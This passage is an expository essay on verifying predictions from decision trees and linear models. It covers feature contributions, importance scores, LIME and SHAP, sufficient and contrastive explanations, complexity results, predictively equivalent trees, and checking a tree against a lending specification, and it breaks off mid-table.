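# Verifying machine-learning predictions by inspecting decision trees and linear models

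## Readable models and what it means to verify a prediction

A predictive machine-learning model takes a list of facts about a case, called features, and returns a guess about something unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a tumour is malignant. A training algorithm, rather than a person, produces the model's rule by searching a large family of possible rules for one that fits past cases with known outcomes.

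Some of the rules that machine learning produces are short enough to read. A decision tree may have only half a dozen tests, and a linear model may add up only a few weighted features, so anyone with a pencil can work out what it predicts for a given case. Models like these are called *interpretable models*, and their opposite is a *black box*. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as with a neural network that has millions of weights, or if the function is proprietary. A bank's proprietary three-line scoring rule is therefore a black box to people outside the bank, although people inside can read it.

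Readable models appeal to people who have to check predictions because the explanation is the calculation itself. But "checking a prediction" can mean confirming what the model computed, that the model obeys some rule, or that the prediction is correct, such as that a loan applicant will repay. Reading the calculation helps much more with some of these checks than with others.

### How a tree and a linear model reach a prediction

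A decision tree is a branching series of tests. As Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, each internal node tests one feature (for instance, whether a value lies below a threshold), each branch stands for one result of the test, and each leaf carries a predicted class. A case starts at the root and follows the branch that matches each test result until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. The tests along the way are the case's *decision path*. Any path can be written as a rule of the form "if this and this, then that outcome". The rules never conflict, because every case ends at exactly one leaf.

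The training algorithm builds the tree from the top down. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture slides from SLDS-LMU, the algorithm greedily searches for the feature and cut-off that most improve a splitting criterion, splits the data there, and repeats the process within each part. In the simplest version, a leaf predicts the average outcome of the training cases that landed in it.

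A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds the products and a constant, the intercept. A linear classifier then compares the total with a threshold. Logistic regression, the most common variant, passes the total through an S-shaped curve to give a probability between 0 and 1.

How much a feature matters for a particular case depends on its *contribution*, the coefficient multiplied by the feature's value in that case, rather than on the coefficient alone. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the PredictionsPlot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) gives a formula for a car's horsepower: 2.466 times top speed, minus 13.13 times length, plus 0.063 times engine displacement, minus 206.9. Length has by far the largest coefficient, but only because length is in metres. In millimetres, the coefficient would shrink to 0.01313 and every prediction would stay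 the same.

Rousseeuw prefers a centred version, the coefficient times the difference between the case's value and the average value, because it shows what pushed this case above or below a typical one. He tries it on a set of 1,000 German loan applications, using a logistic regression that predicts the chance of a successful loan from seven features, including the loan's size, duration and purpose and the main client's age and sex. The first applicant is a woman in her sixties who wants a small, short loan to buy a television. Every centred term is positive except the one for her high interest rate, and her predicted chance of success exceeds 90%. The second is a young man who wants more money for longer, and his predicted chance is 48%. Rousseeuw then shows the downside of publishing the formula. If the young man gives a used car as the purpose, shortens the loan and has his mother fill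 in the form, the predicted chance rises to 89%.

### One loan rule in two forms

A smaller example makes it possible to look at every case at once. Suppose a lender records three yes/no features, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: savings (*s*), adequate income (*i*), and arrears on an earlier debt (*a*). The lender could use a linear model that approves when

−1 + 2*s* + *i* − *a* ≥ 0.

It could instead use a decision tree whose root tests for arrears. For applicants with arrears, the decision then depends only on savings. For the rest, the tree tests income next, approving those with adequate income and testing those with low income for savings.

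| Savings | Income | Arrears | Linear score | Decision path in the tree | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no arrears, low income, no savings | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | arrears, no savings | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no arrears, adequate income | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | arrears, no savings | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no arrears, low income, savings | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | arrears, savings | approve |
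| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | no arrears, adequate income | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | arrears, savings | approve |

The two models agree on all eight rows. Both compute "savings, or income without arrears", so nobody could tell from the decisions alone which one the lender had installed.

Their explanations differ. The applicant in the seventh row has savings, an adequate income and no arrears. The decision path includes the absence of arrears and the adequate income, but not savings. In the linear model, savings contribute +2, income +1 and arrears 0, so savings look like the main reason for the approval and arrears look irrelevant. Both explanations are *faithful*, meaning that each correctly describes what its model computes. A faithful explanation describes one of possibly several ways to reach an answer.

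The same formula can produce different explanations depending on how its terms are centred and its features are defined. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, each feature averages one half, and Rousseeuw's centred terms for the same person are +1 for savings, +½ for income and +½ for arrears. Having no arrears now counts in the applicant's favour, whereas before centring it contributed nothing. In an example using the German data, Rousseeuw replaces the loan's duration and the number of clients with their sum and difference. The predictions stay the same, but the plot now shows two very large terms that mostly cancel out.

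### Importance scores, curves and explanations from outside

Paths and contributions describe a single case. To see which features a model relies on overall, people usually use a *feature importance* score. Two kinds are very common.

*Impurity importance* applies to trees. Impurity measures how mixed the outcomes are at a node. One common measure, the Gini index, equals 2*p*(1 − *p*) when there are two outcomes and *p* is the share of one of them. It is zero when every case at the node has the same outcome. A feature's importance is the total reduction in impurity from all the splits on that feature, weighted by the share of cases that pass through each split. When each of the eight loan applicants passes through the tree once, the root holds five approvals and three refusals, an impurity of 0.469. The arrears test removes 0.031 of that, the income test 0.063, and the two savings tests the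 remaining 0.375. Savings therefore account for 80% of the importance and arrears for 7%, although every applicant takes the arrears test first, at the root.

*Permutation importance* works on any model. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, from the documentation of a popular programming library, defines it as the drop in a model's score on a table of data when one column is shuffled at random, averaged over several shuffles. If the eight decisions above are the right answers, shuffling savings lowers accuracy by 37.5 percentage points on average, and shuffling income or arrears lowers it by 12.5 points each. The linear model and the tree get identical scores because the method uses only inputs and outputs, whereas impurity importance depends on how the tree is laid out. Arrears therefore come first in the path, last by impurity, and level with income by permutation, and none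 of these rankings is a mistake.

A *generalized additive model*, or GAM, falls between a small linear model and a black box. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, while a GAM passes each feature through its own smooth curve and adds up the results. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) points out that because the model is additive, a person can plot each variable's share of the prediction directly, even when the individual curves are complex. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes *explainable boosting machines* as GAMs built with gradient boosting, a method that adds many small models together. A person can still read a GAM by looking at its curves, though this takes more work than reading one number per feature.

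When a model is a black box that nobody can read, a separate method can produce *post hoc explanations* of its predictions after training. One of the best known is LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME generates many altered versions of the case to be explained and records the black box's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model with a handful of features to these results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The linear model imitates the black box near that case but may be badly wrong further away.

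SHAP, introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides a prediction among the features. It starts with the average prediction, adds the case's feature values one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. When the order matters, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The shares add up to the difference between this case's prediction and the average. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is Rousseeuw's centred term. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," and they do not claim that SHAP improves on a model people can already read.

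In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) distinguish explanations that identify which features a model used from those that show how it used them. A feature ranking with savings at the top is the first kind. The tree shows that income counts only for applicants without arrears, but the ranking does not.

### Three claims an explanation might support

The applicant in the sixth row has savings, a low income and arrears, and both models approve the loan. A checker might want to confirm at least three things about this approval.

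One is a *claim about the model*, a statement of what it computes and from which inputs. For the tree, the claim would be that this case passed the arrears test and then the savings test, and ended at an approving leaf. The evidence is the tree and the applicant's recorded values, and anyone who has both can redo the calculation. They also need some assurance that the tree on paper is the one the lender actually runs. NIST (2021), the US standards agency, includes this sort of correctness in its four principles for explainable AI as "explanation accuracy", which means that an explanation should correctly reflect the system's process for generating the output. A post hoc explanation can't be checked by redoing the calculation. For a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one, the checker has to measure how often its predictions match the original's, which Guidotti and colleagues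 call fidelity in their survey. They distinguish this from accuracy, the rate at which predictions match real outcomes. A surrogate could copy the original perfectly and inherit all of its errors.

A *claim about a requirement* is a claim that the model obeys a given rule on every input in a stated range. If the lender's policy is that nobody in arrears gets a loan, the sixth row is a counterexample, which is enough to show that the model breaks the policy, however clear the explanation for that approval may be. If the policy is instead that arrears must never turn a refusal into an approval, the model follows it, but no single explanation can establish this. Someone has to compare the rows in pairs, or notice that the coefficient on arrears is negative, so arrears can only lower the score. Eight rows are easy to check exhaustively, but thirty yes/no features would give more than a billion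 rows, and the evidence would then have to be a proof or something close to one.

A *claim about the world* is that the prediction is correct (this person will repay) or that a feature really affects the outcome (savings make repayment more likely). The table contains no evidence on either claim. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, express the difference in notation. An unknown process *f*\* links cases to their true outcomes, and training produces a function *f* that approximates it. Reading *f* in full gives complete knowledge of *f*, but measuring how close it is to *f*\* requires outcomes, preferably for cases not used in training. Learning whether savings cause repayment requires an experiment or a careful causal argument. Rousseeuw says explicitly that his plots take the formula as given and leave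 out the observed outcomes. The scikit-learn page similarly warns that permutation importance reflects how much a particular model depends on a feature, not the feature's intrinsic predictive value.

For a single applicant, one of these claims can be true while another is false or still unknown. In the sixth row, the claim about the model is true, and anyone can check it in seconds. The requirement that nobody in arrears gets a loan is not met, and the claim about the world cannot be settled until the loan falls due.

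An explanation can still give indirect evidence about the world if the reader has relevant knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues looked at a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The word has nothing to do with either subject, so the 94% was poor evidence of how the classifier would do on messages from elsewhere. A reader had to know what newsgroup headers look like to draw that conclusion. An absurd reason is good grounds for doubting a prediction, but a sensible reason adds much less support, since even a sensible lending rule will approve some people who default. Only experiments can show how well people make such inferences.

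### The case for readable models, and Lipton's reply

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) offer a cautious version of the proposal that interpretable models make predictions easier to verify. The report, by nearly sixty researchers, is about how AI developers could support claims about their systems. They define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof that a system meets its requirements. They argue that claims about black-box systems are hard to verify when the systems offer neither explanations nor a view of their inner workings. They therefore recommend that AI developers and funders support interpretability research aimed at risk assessment and auditing. The neglected directions they list include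 "constraining models to be interpretable by default", as opposed to trying to interpret them after training.

Brundage and colleagues recommend research into interpretability, but say they are unsure which directions will succeed. They don't think every system has to be interpretable. In their view, a long record of good performance can partly substitute for interpretability, while medicine or driving requires more of it. They say an explanation should give its user enough insight and reflect the model's real behaviour. They also warn that misleading explanations could produce "unjustified trust", in which case interpretability would make verification worse.

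Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. If a separate explanation matched a black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box, so she concludes that a useful post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the reader usually cannot tell which cases those are. Even where it matches the model's prediction, it may give the wrong reasons. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data she describes. An imitation might reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, even though the model does not use race. An interpretable model avoids these problems because the model that makes the prediction is also the explanation.

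She adds several practical points. Bias is easier to detect and debate when the calculation is in view. A judge who can read a risk model can see that it omits the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that. When something goes wrong with an explained black box, the developers have two models to troubleshoot, the black box and the explanation. Her main piece of experience comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records that went back to the 1890s. Being able to interpret the models helped the team to correct faults in the data and uncover false assumptions about how the data had come about. (Rudin also denies that interpretability generally costs accuracy on data of this kind, which is a question for benchmarks.)

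How strong is this? On claims about the model it seems to me hard to dispute for anything small enough to read.

The claim that errors are easier to find is instead about people, and the grid project is a single case, reported by a participant, with no parallel team working from a black box. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works, not how the world works, so even complete success on her terms would not establish whether the applicant will repay.

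In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) objects to the habit of calling a model interpretable because of the family it belongs to, and distinguishes several things the term might mean. *Simulatability* means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, as when a node in a tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton also considers the transparency of the training algorithm. Linear models do well by this standard because their training has been proven to converge to a unique solution.

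Linear models and decision trees are not always simulatable or decomposable. Lipton concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy tree. A full tree with twenty levels of yes/no tests has more than a million leaves, but each prediction uses only twenty tests. A person can therefore check one applicant's prediction by hand without knowing what the tree does with everyone else. In a linear model with 5,000 non-zero weights, by contrast, even one prediction can require 5,000 products. The calculation accurately shows how the model made the prediction, but it is too long for a reader to take in. Sheh and Monteath make the same point about neural networks, whose developers could print out every weight and activation and have an accurate but useless record.

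Decomposability can instead fail because of the model's inputs. In the loan example, it depends on what "adequate income" means. If *i* were the output of an opaque transformation of forty bank records, the table would be the same and the arithmetic just as easy, but the applicant would learn nothing from them. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) therefore splits interpretability into two parts, one for the model's structure and one for its variables. Lipton thinks opaque inputs are a common problem for linear models, which often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as deep networks.

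He also warns against reading too much into weights that do look meaningful. In a model of flu risk, the coefficient on vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. A reader can read the coefficient correctly in either case, but would need more evidence to treat its sign as a fact about vaccines.

Rudin and Lipton disagree less than their titles suggest. Like Lipton, Rudin says that interpretability can have no all-purpose definition. She adds that sparsity is usually what matters for structured data, because people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two. Recent work has largely adopted Lipton's terms. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) makes simulatability and decomposability explicit design criteria, so that a biologist can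 trace a prediction to particular sequence patterns and compare them with known biology. *Literati* (2026) argues that trees should be compact so that a practitioner has a feasible chance of reconstructing their predictions.

Researchers have not agreed on the size at which a model stops being readable. *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020) observes that people who call linear models or trees interpretable are tacitly assuming "only a handful of predictors". Ribeiro and colleagues regard models with hundreds or thousands of significant features as unreadable, which leaves the range between a handful and hundreds unclassified. Researchers mostly use the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights as a proxy for how hard a model is to read. Guidotti and colleagues surveyed the field in 2018 and found no work with real experiments on how long a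 person needs to understand an explanation.

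## What logic proves about explanations read off a tree or a linear model

A decision path correctly describes how a tree reached a prediction, but it may include tests that weren't needed to determine that prediction. The applicant in the fifth row of the loan table has savings, a low income and no arrears, and the lender's tree tests all three before approving the loan. But everyone with savings gets a loan, whatever their income or arrears, so savings alone guarantee approval. The other two tests are in the path only because they come before the savings test in the tree.

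Computer scientists have turned this observation into formal definitions and proved theorems about trained models. Because the theorems are proved, people mostly disagree about whether the definitions capture what someone needs to check a prediction.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

A model *f* makes a prediction for a case *v*. A set *S* of features is sufficient for that prediction if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*) for every input *x* that matches *v* on all the features in *S*. A sufficient set is a *sufficient reason* (many papers call it an abductive explanation) if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. "Every input" covers every combination of feature values, including ones that no real applicant has.

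A *contrastive explanation* is a set *C* of features such that changing only those features can change the prediction, with the rest held at their values in *v*. Again, no smaller set inside *C* may have this property. A contrastive explanation describes what would have to be different for the prediction to change, whereas a sufficient reason explains why the model made the prediction.

For the applicant in the fifth row, savings are the only sufficient reason and the only contrastive explanation. The seventh applicant, with savings, an adequate income and no arrears, has two sufficient reasons: the savings alone, or the income and lack of arrears together. There are also two contrastive explanations, because a refusal would require losing the savings and either losing the income or falling into arrears. Here, as in any model, every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive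 explanation. Otherwise, someone could change the prediction without changing the features that supposedly guarantee it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, give the full version of this result, which lets a program compute all the explanations of one kind from all those of the other.

The seventh applicant's path, which never tests savings, is the longer of the two sufficient reasons.

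### How much of a path is unnecessary

One can trim a path by dropping its features one at a time, putting a feature back if the prediction could change without it. In a tree, the prediction cannot change if, for every leaf with the opposite prediction, the remaining values contradict at least one test on the way there. The loan tree has two leaves that predict refusal, and an applicant can reach either of them only without savings. For the fifth applicant, arrears and then income can be dropped, but savings must stay.

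One sweep through the features is enough to find a reason with nothing left to remove, though not always the smallest one. This works because if dropping a feature breaks the guarantee while many others are still fixed, dropping it will also break the guarantee when fewer are fixed. If the sweep starts from all three of the seventh applicant's features and drops savings first, it ends with income and arrears, even though savings alone would be enough.

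*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) proved that the gap in length between a path and a sufficient reason can be arbitrarily large. Its example is a rule that accepts a case if features 1 and 2 both hold, or 3 and 4 both hold, and so on through the pairs. Suppose only the first feature of each pair holds, except in the last pair, where both do. With 20 features, the tree tests all 20 before it accepts the case, although the last two are a sufficient reason. The tree contains no superfluous nodes, so more careful pruning would not help.

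They then measured how common this is, training trees on 80 public data sets with two tools. One was an optimal-tree package from Interpretable AI, which they limited to a depth of six. The other, ITI, tended to grow deeper trees.

| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with at least one unnecessary test, on average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of the feature space those paths cover, on average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
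| Largest share of the feature space in any tree | 89% | 98% |

Results vary widely around the averages. On the German credit data, 38% of the paths in the depth-six tree were redundant, but they covered only 10% of the feature space. On a set of lending data, the figures were 73% and 80%. The share of the feature space can differ from the share of applicants, because it counts every combination of values once, however rare. *No silver bullet* reports a more useful measure, calculated over the cases in each data set. For the worst data set, about 60% of the tests in an average explanation from an Interpretable AI tree could be removed. Many data sets also had some cases whose explanations contained no removable tests.

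Even very small trees can have paths with unnecessary conditions. For a textbook data set about whether to play tennis, the Interpretable AI package produced a tree that tests humidity and then the outlook. On a humid, overcast day, the tree predicts play and the path includes both conditions, but an overcast outlook leads to the same prediction at any humidity.

A better training algorithm can't remove the redundancy in general. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found it in provably optimal sparse trees and in trees printed in textbooks. They also proved that only a very restricted class of functions has a tree with no redundant paths. The lender's rule is outside that class. It has just two sufficient reasons for approval, savings and "income without arrears", and a tree with no redundancy would need a leaf for each. But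 the seventh applicant satisfies both, and in a tree every case ends at exactly one leaf. So however the lender arranges the tests, some path will include an unnecessary test.

*No silver bullet* concludes from results like these that interpretable models must themselves be explained by a program that computes sufficient reasons. It calls a model comprehensible only if a person can inspect it and find a sufficient reason with no redundant parts. One example is a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease whose longest paths have 19 tests. Checking one of these paths by hand showed that at least ten of its tests were unnecessary. The paper still sees a good case for using trees, because the missing explanations can be computed quickly. In the 2020 experiments, training an Interpretable AI tree took 70 seconds on average, and removing the redundancy from all its paths took 0.06 seconds.

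### The same check on a linear model

A linear model has no path to trim, but the definition of a sufficient reason still applies. Fix the features in *S* at the applicant's values, set every other feature to its worst value, and see whether the sign of the score can flip. For an approved case with yes/no features, coefficients *w* and intercept *b*, the worst possible score is

*b* + (sum of *wᵢxᵢ* over the features in *S*) + (sum of min(0, *wᵢ*) over the rest).

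If the worst-case score with *S* fixed is still at least zero, *S* is sufficient. With savings fixed at 1, the worst case for the lender's model is a low income and arrears, which gives −1 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 0. The model still approves, so savings are a sufficient reason here too. For a numerical feature, the worst value lies at one end of its permitted range, so checking sufficiency requires knowing that range.

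Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also easy. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives each feature of an approved case the score *wᵢ*(2*xᵢ* − 1), and reverses the sign for a refused case. A positive score means the feature supports the decision. The procedure adds features to *S* from the highest score down and stops as soon as the decision holds even in the worst case. For the seventh applicant, the scores are 2 for savings, 1 for income and 1 for arrears, and savings alone are enough.

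These scores are exactly twice Rousseeuw's centred terms when each feature averages one half. The tree's path and the linear model's contributions are different explanations of this applicant's approval, but the two models have identical sufficient reasons, because sufficient reasons are defined only by what a model predicts.

### Which questions are hard for which models

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared trees, linear classifiers and neural networks by how hard it is to answer four questions about a prediction. All the features are yes/no. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other labels in the table mark problems that have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP or a similarly unexpected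 equality holds.

| Question | Trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features fix the prediction? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most *k* features flip the prediction? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
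| With some features fixed, how many inputs lead to approval? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Questions about neural networks are strictly harder to answer than the same questions about decision trees or linear classifiers, except for counting, where neural networks tie with linear classifiers. This fits the common opinion that neural networks are less interpretable. Neither trees nor linear classifiers are easier on every question, because they combine features differently.

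In a linear model, each feature moves the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, so ranking the features is enough to find the smallest sufficient reason or the smallest change. In a tree, the value of fixing one feature depends on which others are already fixed. A sufficient reason has to block every leaf with the opposite prediction, and one feature may block leaves 1 and 4 while another blocks 2, 3 and 4. Choosing the fewest features that together block all of these leaves is a covering problem, and no known method is fast on every tree. Finding the smallest change in a tree is much simpler. An algorithm can count the tests that the case fails on the path to each opposite leaf and pick the leaf with the lowest count.

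Counting the inputs that receive a given prediction is easier for a tree than for a linear model, because a tree's leaves divide the inputs into groups that never overlap. In the loan tree, the three approving leaves hold two, two and one of the eight possible applicants, so the tree approves five. A linear model has no such groups, so counting its approvals means counting the selections of weights that add up to more than a threshold, and the number of possible selections doubles with every extra feature.

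Barceló and colleagues say that their notion of interpretability is not necessarily the right one. This caution is reasonable because complexity classes describe how the worst case grows as models get larger, so they are of little use for judging a tree with six leaves, where every question in the table is easy. They also describe work for a computer, and a person may be unable to carry out a polynomial-time calculation.

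A question that is hard in the worst case may still be answerable for a tree of ordinary size. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, designed one query language for sufficient reasons, contrastive explanations, smallest changes and related questions. Some of its queries are NP-complete on decision trees, but any fixed query needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. Such solvers already work well on explanation problems for many tree-based models.

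### Guaranteeing short explanations

A fast algorithm for finding the smallest sufficient reason is of limited use if that reason has 50 features. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) therefore calls a family of models interpretable only if every decision has both a sufficient reason and a contrastive explanation of at most *k* features, for some small fixed *k*. According to the paper, decision trees of small bounded depth are the only commonly used model family that meets this definition. In a tree of depth *k*, every path has at most *k* tests and contains a sufficient reason.

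A linear classifier's decisions may have no short explanation, because many small weights can matter jointly. For example, a model that approves if at least 51 of 101 yes/no features hold is linear, with every coefficient equal to 1, and can be described in a sentence. But no set of fewer than 51 features fixes any of its decisions. This seems to me as much a problem with the definition of an explanation as with the model, since "a majority of the features held" is a good explanation but not a set of features that fixes the decision.

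Short sufficient reasons guarantee short contrastive ones. Any case with the opposite prediction has a few values that fix that prediction, and copying them into the present case flips its prediction. The converse is false. If a model's prediction depends on whether the number of 1s is even, changing any single feature flips the prediction, but a sufficient reason has to include every feature.

Cooper and colleagues also proved that if *k* features are always enough to explain a decision, then at most 2*kᵏ* sets of features explain every decision the model can make, however many features it has. For *k* = 3, the limit is 54 sets. Models other than shallow trees can also have short explanations. For example, two features are always enough to explain a decision by the rule "*a* and *b*, or *c* and *d*", yet any tree for it has a path with four tests. Cooper and colleagues propose a new family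 of rule-based models that includes such rules. On 11 data sets, its accuracy was broadly comparable with that of trees with the same *k*.

Another way to shorten an explanation is to give up certainty. Subercaseaux and colleagues use a linear model with 1,000 yes/no features in which the first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the threshold is 1,250. When every feature is 1, a minimal sufficient reason consists of the first feature and any 250 others. If only the first is fixed and a coin toss decides each of the others, about 500 of them will be 1, twice as many as are needed to reach the threshold. The prediction then stays the same with probability above 0.999999, so the first feature alone is a better explanation for almost any purpose.

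Calculating such probabilities exactly for a linear model is as hard as the counting problem in the table. A program can instead estimate them by sampling random inputs and pick features by the same ranking as before. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that this method efficiently finds a smallest explanation for a probability within a chosen margin of the target. For decision trees, even the approximate problem is hard, because there is no ranking to follow.

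Their motivating example is a bank customer who learns that 95% of applicants with the same few characteristics would also be refused. But the guarantee applies to inputs in which each free feature is set by a fair coin toss. Among real applicants, incomes, savings and debts are correlated, so the share who would be refused could be a good deal higher or lower than 95%.

Certain explanations have a milder version of the same problem, because they allow for inputs that cannot occur. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) add background knowledge to the check, such as the fact that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000. Given that fact, a path that tests for both a job and a salary above 50,000 doesn't need the job test. The explanation gets shorter, but its guarantee now depends on the background facts being right as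 well as on the model.

### Trees that look different and compute the same thing

The lender could rearrange its tree to test for savings first. It would approve everyone with savings, check the income of the rest, and check for arrears only if their income is adequate. The new tree has four leaves instead of five and makes the same eight decisions. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls such trees *predictively equivalent* and describes the problems they cause.

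Rearranging the tree changes the feature importances, even though every applicant's outcome stays the same. Savings' share of the impurity importance falls from 80% to 60%, and that of arrears rises from 7% to 27%. The arrangement also matters when a value is missing. If an applicant has savings but no arrears record, the original tree cannot get past its first test, while the rearranged one approves the loan.

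Equivalent trees are common in practice. McTavish and colleagues collected all the sparse trees that came close to the best score on several data sets. On COMPAS, which records whether people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison, they found about 12,800 such trees on average, which represented only about 2,100 different functions. On a data set about shopping coupons, 666 trees represented only 55 functions. To address this, they convert each tree into a shortest list of sufficient conditions, which for the lender is "savings, or income without arrears". They proved that two trees are equivalent exactly when this conversion gives the same list for both.

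The conversion can be very slow. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) built a family of trees to trigger the worst case. The original method took about 46 minutes on a tree with 39 nodes and had not finished after more than 40 hours on one with 45. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also point out that some functions have several equally short lists of conditions, so a program that doesn't always choose the same one could classify equivalent trees as different.

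Their alternative compares the trees directly. It pairs each path in the first tree with each path in the second that ends in a different prediction, and checks whether any input could follow both. The trees disagree on any such input, and if there is none, they are equivalent. The check took under eight minutes on a tree with 6,003 nodes. An auditor who approved one tree and later received a rearranged version could use it to prove that both trees give the same prediction for every input.

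Equivalent trees provably always have the same sufficient reasons, even when their tests are arranged differently. That arrangement partly determines a path or an impurity score.

### Is a redundant path a bad explanation?

A defender of decision trees can reply that a path with redundant tests still gives a correct explanation. Izza and colleagues agree that, in their formal set-up, the tests on a path always entail the prediction at its end. According to Siala and colleagues, a person can read a correct explanation straight off a set of rules if no two rules with different outcomes ever apply to the same input. A tree always meets this condition, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is as short as it could be.

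The longer explanation, the full path, may even be easier to check. In a depth-six tree, a person can confirm the path with at most six comparisons. To confirm that one of those six features is sufficient, they must examine every leaf with the opposite prediction, and there may be dozens, so someone checking without software would do better with the path.

The redundancy misleads readers who assume that every test on the path mattered. The fifth applicant's path includes "no arrears", which suggests that a clean record helped. But savings alone were a sufficient reason for approval, so the lender would have approved the same person with arrears. If the lender's policy is to refuse anyone in arrears, a reader can see the breach from the shorter explanation but not from the path. Izza and colleagues (2022) worry about a similar effect in medicine, where unnecessary conditions could distract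 a physician from the symptoms that decided the diagnosis.

Trimming can also mislead. A reader who sees only "savings" for the seventh applicant won't learn that income without arrears would also have been enough, and might wrongly conclude that losing the savings would mean a refusal. For a small tree, it is safest to show the path together with all the sufficient reasons.

Izza and colleagues wrote in 2022 that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable". How far to accept this depends on their stated premise that interpretability means short explanations. *No silver bullet* adds that most people would be unable to spot the short reason in a tree and would find it easier to relate to. Both claims are plausible, but the paper didn't test them on anyone. The theorems do refute the assumption that every test on a path contributed to the prediction. They don't refute Rudin's argument,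 which requires only that the path is the real calculation.

None of these proofs uses the true outcomes. If someone had shuffled the repayment records before the lender trained its model, the resulting tree would be worthless, but a program could still compute its sufficient reasons and prove every one of them correct. The tennis tree has a single leaf that predicts no play, with a software-assigned confidence of 75%. Any day that reaches this leaf is certain to get that prediction, but the software estimates that the prediction is wrong one time in four.

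## Proving that a model meets a requirement on every input

A sufficient reason guarantees the prediction for one case and for others that share a few specific values with it, but a lender's policy covers everyone who might apply, including people unlike anyone in the training data. The loan table covered every possible applicant in eight rows. Once income is recorded as an amount, there are too many possibilities to list, so a check has to handle whole ranges of values at once.

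The first step is to write the requirement as a precise formula, called a *specification*. A typical specification defines a region of inputs and an output the model must never give for any input in that region. An input in the region that gets the forbidden output is a counterexample. A proof that no counterexample exists shows that the model meets the specification.

### Checking one tree or one linear model

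If every test in a tree compares a single feature with a threshold, the inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box, with an interval of allowed values for each feature. Suppose a leaf's box runs from *lᵢ* up to *rᵢ* on feature *i*, and the region in the specification runs from *uᵢ* up to *vᵢ*. The two overlap exactly when

max(*lᵢ*, *uᵢ*) < min(*rᵢ*, *vᵢ*) for every feature *i*.

The tree meets the specification if no leaf with the forbidden output overlaps the region, so one pass through the leaves is enough.

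Suppose the lender now records income, from 0 to 200 thousand a year, and debt share, the percentage of income spent on debt payments. Its policy is to refuse anyone with a debt share of 50% or more. The trained tree has four leaves.

| Leaf | Income (thousands) | Debt share (%) | Output | Overlap with debt shares of 50–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–20 | 0–40 | refuse | (output allowed) |
| 2 | 20–200 | 0–40 | approve | none, since max(0, 50) is more than min(40, 100) |
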